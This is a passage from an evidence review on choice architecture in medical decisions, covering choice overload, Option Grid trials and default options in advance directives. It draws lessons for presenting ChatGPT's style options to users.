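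The trial is evidence against the simplest intervention, a bare instruction to consider the options carefully. It does not show that thinking or decision aids are useless. More than half the patients already had a living will, so many had probably thought about their choices beforehand. A good decision aid also helps much more than a minute alone with a question, because it describes the likely outcomes and gives people a way to compare them. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 20 percentage points, so it was too small to rule out modest effects.

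### How many options to offer

The best-known experiment on the number of options, published in 2000, set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams in a Californian supermarket. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one, but only 3% of those who stopped at the larger one bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller. Out of every 100 passers-by, about 2 bought jam when there were 24 to choose from and 12 did when there were 6. Psychologists call this *choice overload*, in which extra options, past some point, make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose.

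Choice overload has been hard to reproduce. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. On a scale where positive numbers mean overload, the average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (−0.09 to 0.12), which is practically zero. A repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket found no overload. Published papers were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones.

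In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations of 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they are trying to choose with as little effort as possible. The overall effect of overload was significant once they took these conditions into account.

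The two results can be reconciled. Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged over experiments with opposite results, and they too found that people with expertise or clear preferences do better with more options. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that satisfaction rises as options are added and then falls, with a turning point that varies with the person and the task. This could explain the contradictions. Suppose a newcomer to coffee is happiest with 8 varieties and an expert with 30. An experiment comparing 6 varieties with 24 could find overload in the newcomer and the reverse in the expert. The average effect may then be close to zero, even though both people responded to the number of options. Such an average is therefore a poor reason to ignore overload, though the jam study doesn't justify expecting it everywhere.

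Very short menus have drawbacks too. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* compared offering people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. Those offered 4 or 16 seemed more likely to do an exercise, and were more satisfied with their decision, than those offered only one.

ChatGPT's seven styles are about as many as the average small set in the experiments, so their number alone is unlikely to overwhelm users. Users set the style and each characteristic separately, so they don't have to compare all 567 combinations. Uncertain preferences are a more plausible problem, because few people have had reason to decide how candid they want software to be. However, these experiments mostly measured whether people chose something and how satisfied they were, not how well they chose.

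### The order of the options

The order of options is one of the easiest features to test, since a researcher only has to shuffle the list, but none of the trials of medical decisions described here tested it. The review by Witteman and colleagues could not have determined the effect of order, because it excluded experiments that varied only how an exercise presented its information.

The order of the options may have affected answers in the trial of instinct and reflection. Rubin and colleagues also asked patients about their general approach to care, always listing low intensity first, then moderate, then high. Low intensity appealed to 45% of the reflective group and 30% of the instinctive group. People under mental strain may favour the middle option or the one they heard last, and either habit would have drawn the instinctive group away from low intensity. The researchers raise this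 possibility but could not test it because they used only one order.

### What a designer could use

The strongest case is for letting people rate what matters to them and then showing how well each option fits. Users should be able to add their own concerns, since a model with a fixed list can't account for anything missing from it. The calculation for Carol, for instance, left out the chance that the cancer would return. Pickles and colleagues recommend giving everyone the short version and putting the long one online for those who want it. That seems sensible for a menu too, although they only tested the two versions separately.

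Nobody has shown that a values exercise can make up for missing information in a bare list of options. The exercises in these trials generally accompanied information about benefits and harms, and the best ones needed it to calculate how well each option fit a person's values. OpenAI gives users no such figures for ChatGPT's styles, so even if a user stated her values perfectly, there would be no data to match them with.

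## Trials of Option Grids, one-page comparison tables used in consultations

An Option Grid is a one-page table that a patient and clinician read together. Each column is a treatment, each row is a question patients often ask, and each cell gives a short answer based on research. Elwyn, Lloyd and colleagues, in *Option Grids*, present it as an alternative to the decision aids studied in most of the evidence, which are much longer and used by patients on their own. It is the closest thing in medicine to a menu of AI trade-offs, because it puts whole options side by side and lets the reader weigh them.

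The grid for osteoarthritis of the knee has three columns and six rows. Four of the rows, slightly shortened, run as follows:

| | Painkillers | Steroid injections | Knee replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it reduce my pain? | Tablets like ibuprofen work for 50 in 100 people | Some people get good relief | About 90 in 100 people lose most or all of their pain, over time |
| What are the risks? | Constipation with codeine; stomach bleeding with long use of ibuprofen | Small risk of cartilage damage if frequent; infection is uncommon | Wound infection in 5 in 100; blood clot in the leg in 2 in 100 |
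| How soon will I feel better? | Within a few days | Within a week or so | Full recovery usually takes 6 to 12 months |
| Will I need more treatment? | Perhaps, if things don't improve | Relief lasts up to a month or so; no more than 4 injections a year | Most new knees last 15 years |

Since every column has a cell for risks, nobody can present a treatment by its benefits alone. But some cells give numbers and others only words, so a patient can compare 90 in 100 with 50 in 100 but not with "some people". The grid also isn't completely neutral, because a note above the table advises patients to get fit, lose weight and consider physiotherapy first, and adds that surgery normally comes after other treatments have failed. Unlike the best values exercises, a grid doesn't ask patients to rate anything or calculate which option fits them, and leaves that to the conversation.

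### The knee osteoarthritis trial

Elwyn, Pickles and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting shared decision making using an Option Grid for osteoarthritis*, tested this grid with six physiotherapists at a clinic in Oldham, near Manchester. They used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which everyone starts without the intervention and switches to it at different times. Each physiotherapist saw six patients in the usual way, had 30 minutes of training, and then saw six more with the grid, for a total of 72 patients. The order of switching is normally randomised, but the trial's entry in the public register ISRCTN, *Trial of Option Grid for Arthritis of the knee (TOGA)*, describes it as non-randomised.

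The researchers recorded the consultations and scored how far the physiotherapist shared the decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Evaluating the impact of using an Option Grid for osteoarthritis*, a conference summary, reports that the average rose from 29.4 to 37.8, with a confidence interval for the increase of about 4 to 12 points. Patients' knowledge rose by 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.5), equivalent to 18 points out of 100. This is somewhat more than the 12 points in the Cochrane review, though the interval is wide enough to include 12.

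Every consultation with the grid came after the training, so the training may explain some of the increase. The physiotherapists also knew what the researchers were listening for, and a research nurse sat in the room.

That nurse interviewed all 72 patients straight afterwards. In *Patients’ views on the use of an Option Grid for knee osteoarthritis*, Kinsey, Firth and colleagues (2017) report that patients who had used the grid were more aware of having several options and could often recall the risks. One man had believed everybody who had a knee replacement eventually got back to normal, and learned from the grid that some do not. Without the grid, physiotherapists tended to discuss only the treatment they thought most likely. Some patients didn't mind this. One woman assumed she would hear about the risks of surgery at her pre-operative appointment, by which time she would already have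 chosen it. Kinsey and colleagues could not tell whether the grid changed which treatment people wanted, partly because many had arrived with no preference beyond getting the knee fixed.

The conference summary also reports that health literacy and neighbourhood deprivation made no difference to how much the physiotherapists shared decisions. It is tempting to conclude that the grid works equally well for everyone, but 72 patients are far too few to show that. Only 17 of them had poor health literacy, 8 with the grid and 9 without. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If we compare the grid's effect on these 17 with its effect on the other 55, the margin of error is roughly

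1.96 × 11 × √(1/8 + 1/28 + 1/9 + 1/27) ≈ 12 points either way.

The grid's average effect was only about 8 points, so the trial could not distinguish between no effect on people with poor health literacy and twice the effect on everyone else.

### What Matters Most

A much larger trial tested grids for the decision that Ruth and Carol faced, between mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery. In *What Matters Most*, Durand, Yen and colleagues (2021) randomised 16 surgeons at four American cancer centres. They randomised surgeons rather than patients because a surgeon who had learned to use a grid might talk differently to all their patients. Five surgeons used a one-page text grid, six used a picture grid and five carried on as usual. The picture grid spread the same evidence over four pages, with more images, fewer words and a prompt to discuss costs. The team designed it with and for women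 with low incomes or little formal education.

The groups ended up very unequal, with 66 patients in the text group, 248 in the picture group and 257 in usual care, because the surgeons with the text grid saw fewer eligible women. The main outcome was decision quality, which combined what the woman knew, whether her treatment matched her preferences, and how far she was involved in the decision. The table gives the difference from usual care, with confidence intervals. Scales differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

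| Outcome | Text grid | Picture grid |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.23 higher (−0.12 to 0.58) | 0.27 higher (0.01 to 0.53) |
| Treatment matched preferences | 0.04 higher (−0.77 to 0.83) | 0.36 lower (−0.86 to 0.12) |
| Involvement in the decision | 1.18 higher (0.23 to 2.13) | 0.82 higher (0.01 to 1.62) |
| Shared decision-making, scored from recordings | 28.9 higher (8.0 to 49.9) | 24.7 higher (5.9 to 43.5) |
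| Shared decision-making, scored by patients | 0.15 higher (−0.04 to 0.34) | 0.17 higher (0.03 to 0.32) |
| Regret, over all follow-ups | 6.5 lower (−34.5 to 21.5) | 19.2 lower (−39.5 to 1.2) |

The grids clearly changed the conversations, and women who used the picture grid knew more and took a larger part in the decision. But neither grid changed which operation women had or made them more likely to get the one that matched their preferences, which is what would have mattered to Carol. Durand and colleagues tell lay readers that grids with pictures "helped women make better breast cancer surgery choices", which goes further than these results support.

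The two grids had almost the same estimated effect on knowledge. Only the picture grid's result was statistically significant, mainly because nearly four times as many women used it, so the trial also doesn't show that pictures work and text does not. Durand and colleagues found no significant difference between the grids on any outcome. They had recruited about half as many patients as originally planned, and they told reviewers for the trial's funder that they could not compare the grids directly, according to PCORI's *Final Research Report*.

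The evidence for lower regret is weak. About a week after surgery, women in the picture group scored 23 points lower than those in usual care, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100, but the confidence interval ran from 1 to 45 points. The groups did not differ significantly at 12 weeks or one year. Only 131 women answered the one-year survey, mostly because the study ended before the others were due to take it, so the trial could have missed a lasting effect.

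Surgeons in both groups differed greatly on most outcomes. With five or six surgeons in each group, one unusually good or bad communicator can shift the average, so the intervals are wide. Durand and Elwyn, who led the research, helped develop Option Grids and receive consulting income from EBSCO Health, which holds the licence.

### Results by socioeconomic group

About a third of the women had lower socioeconomic status, defined as having at least two of the following: a low income, less education or inadequate insurance. The gap in knowledge between these women and the others was 0.36 points smaller with the picture grid than with usual care (0.09 to 0.63). The picture grid also narrowed the gap in quality of life between women with low and high health literacy. It did not narrow the gaps in involvement, shared decision-making, choice of operation or the match between treatment and preferences.

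The text grid may have had the opposite effect on regret. The difference in regret between women with less and more education was 51 points larger with the text grid than with usual care (17 to 84). That is half the length of the scale, an implausibly large effect for a one-page table. Durand and colleagues advise caution about the estimate, which comes from 66 patients of five surgeons. The same caution should probably apply to the picture grid's more favourable results, since the team tested five characteristics (insurance, education, socioeconomic status, health literacy and language) against several outcomes, and a few significant results would turn up by chance. The knowledge result deserves the most trust because the researchers had predicted it and designed the picture grid to produce it.

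After the trial, Schubbe, Yen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 43 of the patients for *Implementation and sustainability factors of two early-stage breast cancer conversation aids*. Better-off women more often thought that the grid had influenced the discussion with the surgeon, while poorer women more often thought that it had influenced their decision. If so, errors or bias in a grid would do more harm to poorer women, because they rely on it more when deciding.

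### How far surgeons still steered

A surgeon can go through a balanced table and still tell the patient what to do. In *An absence of equipoise*, Politi, Saunders and colleagues (2021) looked for this in transcripts of 142 of the trial's consultations, which involved 13 surgeons. They sorted the surgeons' remarks using a published list of ways to recommend a treatment, ordered from most to least authoritative, and added a category for presenting the options as comparable. Many consultations fell into several categories.

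| What the surgeon did | Usual care (45 visits) | Assigned a grid (97 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Presented the options as comparable | 64% | 100% |
| Pronouncement: announced a treatment without asking the patient | 51% | 36% |
| Suggestion: recommended one before asking, but called it her choice | 27% | 27% |
| Proposal: recommended one while treating the decision as joint | 21% | 26% |
| Offer: backed an option as if the patient had raised it | 40% | 40% |
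| Assertion: described a benefit or drawback, sometimes to steer | 71% | 66% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Surgeons with a grid announced a treatment less often, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They all presented the options as comparable at every visit, so in more than a third of their visits they must have done both.

Surgeons often made their pronouncements early. Before turning to the picture grid, one described removing the tumour as simply what happens next and added, "I'm not cutting off your whole breast." Others used the grid to steer patients towards breast-conserving surgery, pointing out that it is the smaller operation without mentioning radiotherapy or the chance of a second operation. One surgeon brought out the grid only after the patient had said what she wanted.

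Most of the steering was towards breast-conserving surgery. That would have suited Carol, who wanted to keep her breast, but Ruth would have had to resist it to avoid radiotherapy. Among the sampled patients, 77% of those whose surgeons had a grid chose breast-conserving surgery, compared with 78% of those in usual care.

The surgeons may have had good reasons for recommending one operation. Politi and colleagues mention that the risk of recurrence adds up over a young woman's lifetime, that a longer operation is riskier for someone in poor health, and that professional bodies press surgeons to do fewer mastectomies. Patients also ask for advice, and shared decision-making includes recommendations based on a woman's own priorities. But each surgeon had confirmed that these women could have either operation, and many recommended one before finding out what the woman cared about.

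### The table and the clinician

None of these trials had a group of clinicians who received only the training or only the grid, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed. In a minority of the visits with pronouncements, surgeons who had been given a grid presented the options as comparable without using it, which suggests that the training, or simply being in the trial, was enough to produce that behaviour. Most surgeons in usual care also presented the options as comparable, though they had neither the training nor the grid. Surgeons varied widely even when they had the same grid.

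The gain in knowledge probably came more from the table. The knee patients could repeat facts from it, and many of the decision aids in the Cochrane review taught people about as much without a specially trained clinician. The improvement in shared decision-making depends far more on the clinician, because the score measures what the clinician does.

The grids' largest benefits were to the quality of the consultation, and a person choosing a style for ChatGPT won't have one. A similar table for AI styles might still teach them the drawbacks of each style, but *What Matters Most* gives little reason to expect that the table alone would change their choice.

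### Grids in routine use

*The UPFRONT project* (Forcino, Durand and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens in ordinary practice, without the reminders to use the grid that researchers give clinicians in a trial. Five American gynaecology clinics introduced grids for uterine fibroids, starting at different times in random order. Fibroids are non-cancerous growths in the womb that can cause pain and heavy bleeding, and the treatments range from waiting to a hysterectomy.

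The project succeeded by the usual measures of uptake. Of 74 eligible clinicians, 72 agreed to use the grid, and it reached a reported 2,553 patients. That total adds the paper copies that staff gave out to the times the electronic version was opened, so it may count some patients twice. Forcino and colleagues could not reliably identify everyone who should have received a grid, so they could not calculate what percentage did. Among patients who answered a survey after the clinics introduced the grids, 65% remembered getting one.

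The survey also asked patients to rate how well the clinician had involved them. Two comparisons of the share who gave top marks point in different directions:

| Comparison | Gave top marks |
|---|---|
| Patients who received a grid, against those who did not | 69% against 59% |
| All patients after the clinic introduced grids, against all patients before | 63% against 64% |

If 65% of patients received a grid and each became 10 percentage points more likely to give top marks, the overall figure should have risen by six or seven points, but it did not rise. Forcino and colleagues think uneven delivery limited the grids' effect, but that should only shrink the overall improvement, not remove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the 10-point gap is that clinicians who already involved their patients were more likely to hand out grids, or that patients who had a good conversation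 were more likely to remember receiving one. The before-and-after comparison avoids this problem and is the better guide, although the pandemic interrupted the project and the patients surveyed were not a random sample.

Recordings of 57 visits are consistent with this, with an average score for shared decision-making of 17% before the grids were introduced and 16% afterwards. In What Matters Most, the same scoring method had shown a rise of 25 to 29 points. Clinicians in both projects had about an hour of training, so the length of training can't explain the difference, but the support they received afterwards may. As Schubbe and colleagues describe, researchers visited the breast surgeons during the trial and gave them feedback on how they used the grid. In the fibroids project, the regular feedback went to each clinic's lead and covered how many patients had received a grid. A company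 that counted how many users opened its menu would be measuring much the same thing.

The clinicians were only mildly positive about the grids. On a scale from −5 to 5, their attitudes averaged 1.6 at the start and 1.9 at the end.

Many researchers expected clinicians to use decision aids more if the aids were built into electronic health records. In *Integrating Option Grid Patient Decision Aids in the Epic Electronic Health Record*, Scalia, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) followed an attempt to do this at the five health systems in the fibroids project, which all used Epic. Adding a button that opened the grids took up to 18 months and 27 meetings. Staff had to get a place in the software team's queue, pass security and technical reviews, and then configure, test and launch the button. Four of the systems finished, and the fifth stopped because it lost staff and money during the pandemic. The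 button was placed under "More" in a toolbar in the patient's chart. Clinicians who clicked it had to find the fibroids grid in a list of about 30, then select the treatments to compare.

Scalia and colleagues warn that access may not lead to use, and the patient survey offers some support for this. Of the 205 patients who received a grid during their visit, 173 got it on paper and 23 saw it on a clinic computer, although clinicians may have printed some of the paper copies from the record. Electronic delivery was more common before the visit, when 57 of 112 patients received the grid through an online portal or by similar means. About nine in ten patients were open to receiving the grid before the visit, and about as many were open to receiving it during the visit.

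Someone also has to keep the grids up to date. Schubbe, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous adaptation of conversation aids for uterine fibroids treatment options*, describe repeated revisions over the four-year project. The first draft, in December 2018, listed six treatments in no particular order. Patients and clinicians asked for the grids to include "watch and wait" and to list treatments from least to most intensive. The biggest changes came later, as new research appeared and clinics began offering new procedures, and the grids eventually covered eight options. Comparable tables for AI styles would probably need revising more often, because a new model can change what a style does without changing its name.

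## Trials of preselected options in medical choices

Unlike an Option Grid, ChatGPT's menu marks one style as the default. Medical researchers have tested how defaults affect the care people choose for when they are dying. They used *advance directives*, forms on which people record the treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves.

### Why people keep a preselected option

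*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons people keep a preselected option. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever wrote the form. Or they may feel that they already have it, so switching feels like a loss, and losses usually weigh more than equal gains.

Critics often assume that defaults work for another reason, which is that people don't notice what is happening. Rea, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, summarises their argument that people who knew about the default would resist it, and some would deliberately reject it. Telling people about the default should therefore have a different effect under each explanation.

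| Why people keep the default | What should happen when they learn about it |
|---|---|
| Effort | Little change, unless switching also becomes easier |
| Implied recommendation | A weaker effect if they learn that chance picked the option, a stronger one if someone they trust picked it |
| Loss | Little change once they have begun to think of the option as theirs; perhaps a weaker effect if the warning comes first |
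| Not noticing | No effect, or a swing the other way |

### The advance-directive trials

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) recruited 132 outpatients at the University of Pennsylvania. All were at least 50, had lung cancer or another incurable chest disease, and had never completed an advance directive. They were each randomly given one of three legally valid forms. Every form offered the same choice between a care plan that prioritized comfort and one that prioritized extending life, then asked about five treatments, such as a feeding tube.

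One of the three forms had an X already marked for comfort and for refusing all five treatments, another had an X marked for life extension and for accepting the treatments, and the third had no marks. Patients who disagreed with an X crossed it out and initialed another answer.

*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a later, larger trial by the same team, with 515 patients, most of whom had cancer, at 20 clinics in Pennsylvania. The table shows the percentage who chose comfort care in each trial, first among patients who returned a completed form and then among all patients in the analysis.

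| | Comfort preselected | Nothing preselected | Life extension preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, returned a form (94 patients) | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2013, all (131 patients) | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2020, returned a form (264 patients) | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020, all (492 patients) | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

In the 2013 trial, the preselected options also changed answers about particular treatments. Among patients given the comfort form, 54% did not want a feeding tube, compared with 45% of those given the blank form and 26% of those given the life-extension form. For resuscitation, the figures were 42%, 32% and 20%.

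The gap between the two marked forms gives a rough count of the people who follow the form. Suppose that some patients choose comfort whatever the form, some never do, and the rest accept whatever it marks. In the 2013 trial, 43% chose comfort even with an X against it, and 23% did not choose it even with an X in its favour. The remaining 34% are the followers:

77 − 43 = 34 points in 2013, and 63.5 − 37.5 = 26 points in 2020.

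This assumes that nobody rejects an option because it was preselected. If some people do, more people follow the preselection than the calculation shows. The groups were also small, so the margin of error is about 23 points either way in 2013 and 14 in 2020. Given those margins, the two trials are reasonably consistent, though the later figure deserves more weight.

Among all patients, the gap was only 19 points in 2013 and 12 in 2020, mostly because the researchers counted anyone who did not return a form as not choosing comfort, whichever form they had received. In 2020, 54% of patients returned a form, which alone would shrink a gap of 26 points to about 14. The gap shrank a little further, to 12, because fewer patients returned the comfort form (51%) than the life-extension form (55%).

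The larger gap is a better estimate of how much a preselected X influences people who complete the form, although it would be too large if the comfort form had discouraged people who wanted life extension from completing it. The smaller gap is closer to what a hospital would see in its records if it handed out these forms.

About a third of the patients whose form had a preselected answer still chose differently. The published percentages imply that 26 patients returned the comfort form, 35 the life-extension form and 33 the blank one. Of the 61 with a preselected answer, 6 moved away from comfort and 15 moved to it, or 21 in all. Halpern and colleagues report that 54 of the 94 patients (57%) made a choice that differed from the default, but this figure is misleading because it adds to those 21 the 33 patients with the blank form, for whom nothing was preselected.

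The blank form wasn't quite neutral either. Like the comfort form, it listed comfort first, and people tend to favour the first option on a list. The difference between the two forms may therefore understate how much more often people would choose comfort on the comfort form than on a neutral one.

### A study in China

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, tried to separate the effect of preselection from that of order. They gave 179 hospital patients with advanced cancer one of four forms: the two versions with a preselected option, a blank form listing comfort care first, and a blank form listing life extension first. When the form preselected comfort care, 32.6% of patients chose it, twice the 16.3% who chose it on the blank form that listed it first. When the form preselected life extension, 66% chose it, compared with 32.6% when the form preselected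 comfort care. This 33-point gap is very close to the American result.

On the blank forms, patients chose life extension more often when it was listed second (58%) than when it was listed first (37%), the reverse of the usual order effect. With 43 patients per form, this difference may be due to chance, but it makes the effect of preselecting life extension hard to estimate. The increase is 29 points compared with the blank form that listed it first, 8 points compared with the one that listed it second, and 18 points compared with the two pooled.

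The patients also knew their answers would not affect their treatment, so they had less reason to correct a form they disagreed with. The American trials used real forms, so they are better evidence about choices that matter.

### What happened to the patients

The defaults changed what patients wrote, but the researchers detected no effect on patients' outcomes. In the 2020 trial, the median number of days alive and out of hospital was 554 with the comfort form, 550 with the life-extension form and 486 with the blank one. The groups did not differ in quality of life, decisional conflict, place of death, admissions or hospital costs. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says the team had expected comfort defaults to bring better quality of life, lower costs or greater satisfaction.

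The trial could easily have missed a real effect on care. Only about 12 more patients in every 100 had comfort care on record with the comfort form than with the life-extension form. If choosing comfort gave a patient 60 extra days out of hospital, the group's average would rise by only 7 days, a small change compared with a typical total of 500.

Families and doctors may also give less weight to an answer that was preselected on the form. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues tested this with 1,706 people who played a patient or a patient's spouse. Preselecting comfort on the form roughly doubled the odds that a "patient" would choose it. The researchers then gave everyone a reason to keep the patient alive, such as the birth of a granddaughter, and asked whether to go ahead with treatment. People overrode the form more often when it had contained a default, but only if the patient had accepted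 the default. They had less confidence in answers that matched the default, which was reasonable. Because the illness and the marriage were imaginary, the experiment shows only that giving less weight to preselected answers could explain the 2020 result.

### How large default effects are elsewhere

Default effects of this size are typical. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, it was 27 percentage points. This is directly comparable with the 26 and 34 points in the advance-directive trials, which also compared one default with its opposite. Setting a default where there was none before would usually have a smaller effect.

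Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, 10 were not significant and 2 were negative. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. Two raters also judged how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three causes. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no difference, but few studies had varied it much. Governments sometimes vary it more. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

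Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had a larger average effect, at 0.62. But the effects in small studies were suspiciously large, a common sign of *publication bias*, in which successful experiments are published more often than failed ones.

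In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that provide information, such as labels, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not.

The evidence for defaults is stronger than the title suggests. Defaults belong to a category of nudges that change the structure of a choice. The average effect for this category fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after correction, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and the data were about equally likely whether or not there was an effect on average. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data were three times as likely with an effect as without one. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues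 (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and also found averages near zero, but they named defaults as an exception to their title.

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) replied in *Meaningless Means #1* that an average of results as different as these means little, with or without a correction. Maier's team partly agreed. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they say that they would now call their article "No Overall Evidence" and that some nudges may well work. They still think policymakers should expect little from a nudge picked at random, because they estimate that only 21.5% of the effects exceed 0.3.

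Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a more technical objection. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The corrections assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so if the curve centres near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. Hardly any such results appear in print, so the models treat them as unpublished. The same data would arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and almost none backfired. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, thought unpublished results were the likely cause of the same gap, but the data alone can't settle which explanation is right.

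Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 (0.14 to 0.60) among the positive results. Because this average leaves out the negative results, it could hardly have been zero, so it is a better guide to the effect of nudges that work than to the likely effect of a new one.

Trials with complete records avoid the problem of missing results. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by the economists DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, against 1.4 points in 126 trials by two organisations that test nudges for governments. The comparison covers nudges of all kinds, so we can't tell from it how much the figure for defaults would shrink with complete records.

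The case for default effects in medical choices doesn't depend on these averages. The 2020 trial repeated an earlier trial, using far more patients, and found the same pattern, though somewhat weaker. In a new menu, the effect is probably smaller than 27 points but almost certainly greater than zero.

### No settled view, or a default taken as advice

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many people with serious illnesses have no firm views on how they want to be treated when they are dying. People rarely face this decision and never find out whether they chose well, so they may develop a preference only when they fill in the form. Alternatively, patients may have had a view but deferred to the hospital, taking the preselected answer as the doctors' recommendation.

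The researchers' phone calls look like a test between the two explanations. After the 2013 forms came back, a researcher called each patient, explained how the three forms differed, read out the patient's answers and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 reconsidered. One replaced the person who would make decisions on his behalf, and the other never returned a new form, so nobody changed a treatment choice. If patients had just been following what they took for medical advice, some should have changed their minds when they learned that their form had been assigned at random.

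But the calls came after each patient had signed the form in front of two witnesses or a notary, and a new form would have needed signatures again. Patients who cared only a little therefore had good reason to leave their choice alone. People also dislike admitting that a preselected option swayed them. Still, the calls are evidence against the idea that defaults work only on people who would object if they knew about them.

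Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues ran a better test in *Warning*. They told some people about the default before they filled in a hypothetical advance directive, and told others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. According to Hagmann (2014), in a talk on the experiment also titled *Warning*, the researchers explained that they assigned people to either default, so the preselected answers carried no information about which was better. The default still swayed people, so an implied recommendation can't be the whole explanation, at least for people who are only imagining that they are ill.

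*Nudgeability*, a review of who is susceptible to nudges, describes experiments in which students imagined choosing courses from a list with some preselected. The preselections had more effect when students knew the university administration had made them. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people accepted online defaults more often when the source volunteered that it was using one. Openness about a default may make the source look trustworthy.

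Disclosure can also backfire. When Chew (2023) told people about a default that conflicted with what they wanted, they resented it, which made them more interested in learning how to record their own wishes. This fits the wider finding in the 2026 review *Emotion Beyond Bias* that susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether anyone disclosed the nudge.

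The two readings overlap, because a person without a firm view has more reason to take advice. But the stronger form of Halpern's conclusion, that these patients had no real preferences, goes too far. By the rough count above, about two-thirds of the patients in 2013 and three-quarters in 2020 would have given the same answer whichever option was already marked on the form.

*The Limits of Defaults* describes four experiments in which defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and almost none when they had longer. But defaults still influenced the American patients, who took their forms home, could discuss them with their families and doctors, and had at least ten days before anyone followed up. More time evidently doesn't help much if people have nothing definite to consult. Similarly, in the trial by Rubin and colleagues, a minute's reflection hardly changed patients'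 answers about life support.

None of the trials asked patients about their values before showing them the form. The trials therefore can't show whether the preselected option suited the patients who kept it. They also provide no way to compare a decision aid that helps patients choose in line with their values with a default that may do so by accident.

### Choosing a default for other people

The best argument for setting defaults deliberately is that some default exists anyway. If a patient leaves the form empty and can no longer speak, American hospitals tend to prolong life. Nobody chose that policy with the patient in mind, and in the 2013 trial 61% of patients whose form had nothing preselected asked for comfort care. Making comfort care the default would give more people what they want, and anyone who disagreed could cross it out. Patients don't seem to mind defaults, since average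 satisfaction with their planning two months later was above 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

Halpern and colleagues set conditions for using such forms. Patients must know there is a decision to make and must be able to reject the default easily, and research must first show that defaults improve outcomes that matter to patients. The 2020 trial tested for such an improvement and found none.

The objection that people don't know about the default is much weaker now, since telling them changes so little. *Defaults at Work*, a study of standing desks, reviews research in which disclosure also left people's sense of autonomy and their satisfaction unchanged. A more serious objection would apply even if everyone knew about the default. An advance directive is meant to record what the patient values, for a time when she cannot correct anyone, but for 26 to 34 patients in every 100, the forms recorded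 what the designer had marked. A daughter reading her mother's form in intensive care cannot tell whether the X was a firm wish or a default her mother never crossed out. High satisfaction does not answer this objection, because patients were equally satisfied with opposite defaults.

The designer may also have its own interests. Comfort care usually costs less than intensive care, and the researchers hoped for lower costs among other benefits. A hospital that saves money when patients accept its suggestion is badly placed to decide what they would want, though that doesn't make the default wrong.

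The argument for preselecting what most patients want is weaker than it looked in 2013. On the blank form in 2020, 49.5% chose comfort, so either default would have gone against about half the patients. On the Chinese blank form that listed comfort first, only 16% chose it. Defaults suit decisions in which nearly everyone wants the same thing. For a preference-sensitive decision, a single default will always be wrong for many people. Preselecting mastectomy, for example, would have suited Ruth but made Carol's mistake easier to make.

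When opinion divides evenly, a form with no preselected option is fairer, but some people will skip the question and get whatever care the hospital usually gives. Halpern and colleagues accept that a careful conversation with a trained clinician may be better than any form, but doubt that every patient could get one. A chatbot company can't leave the assistant's style unset, since the assistant has to answer in some way, but it could ask new users to choose a style before their first chat.

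## Regret after a choice

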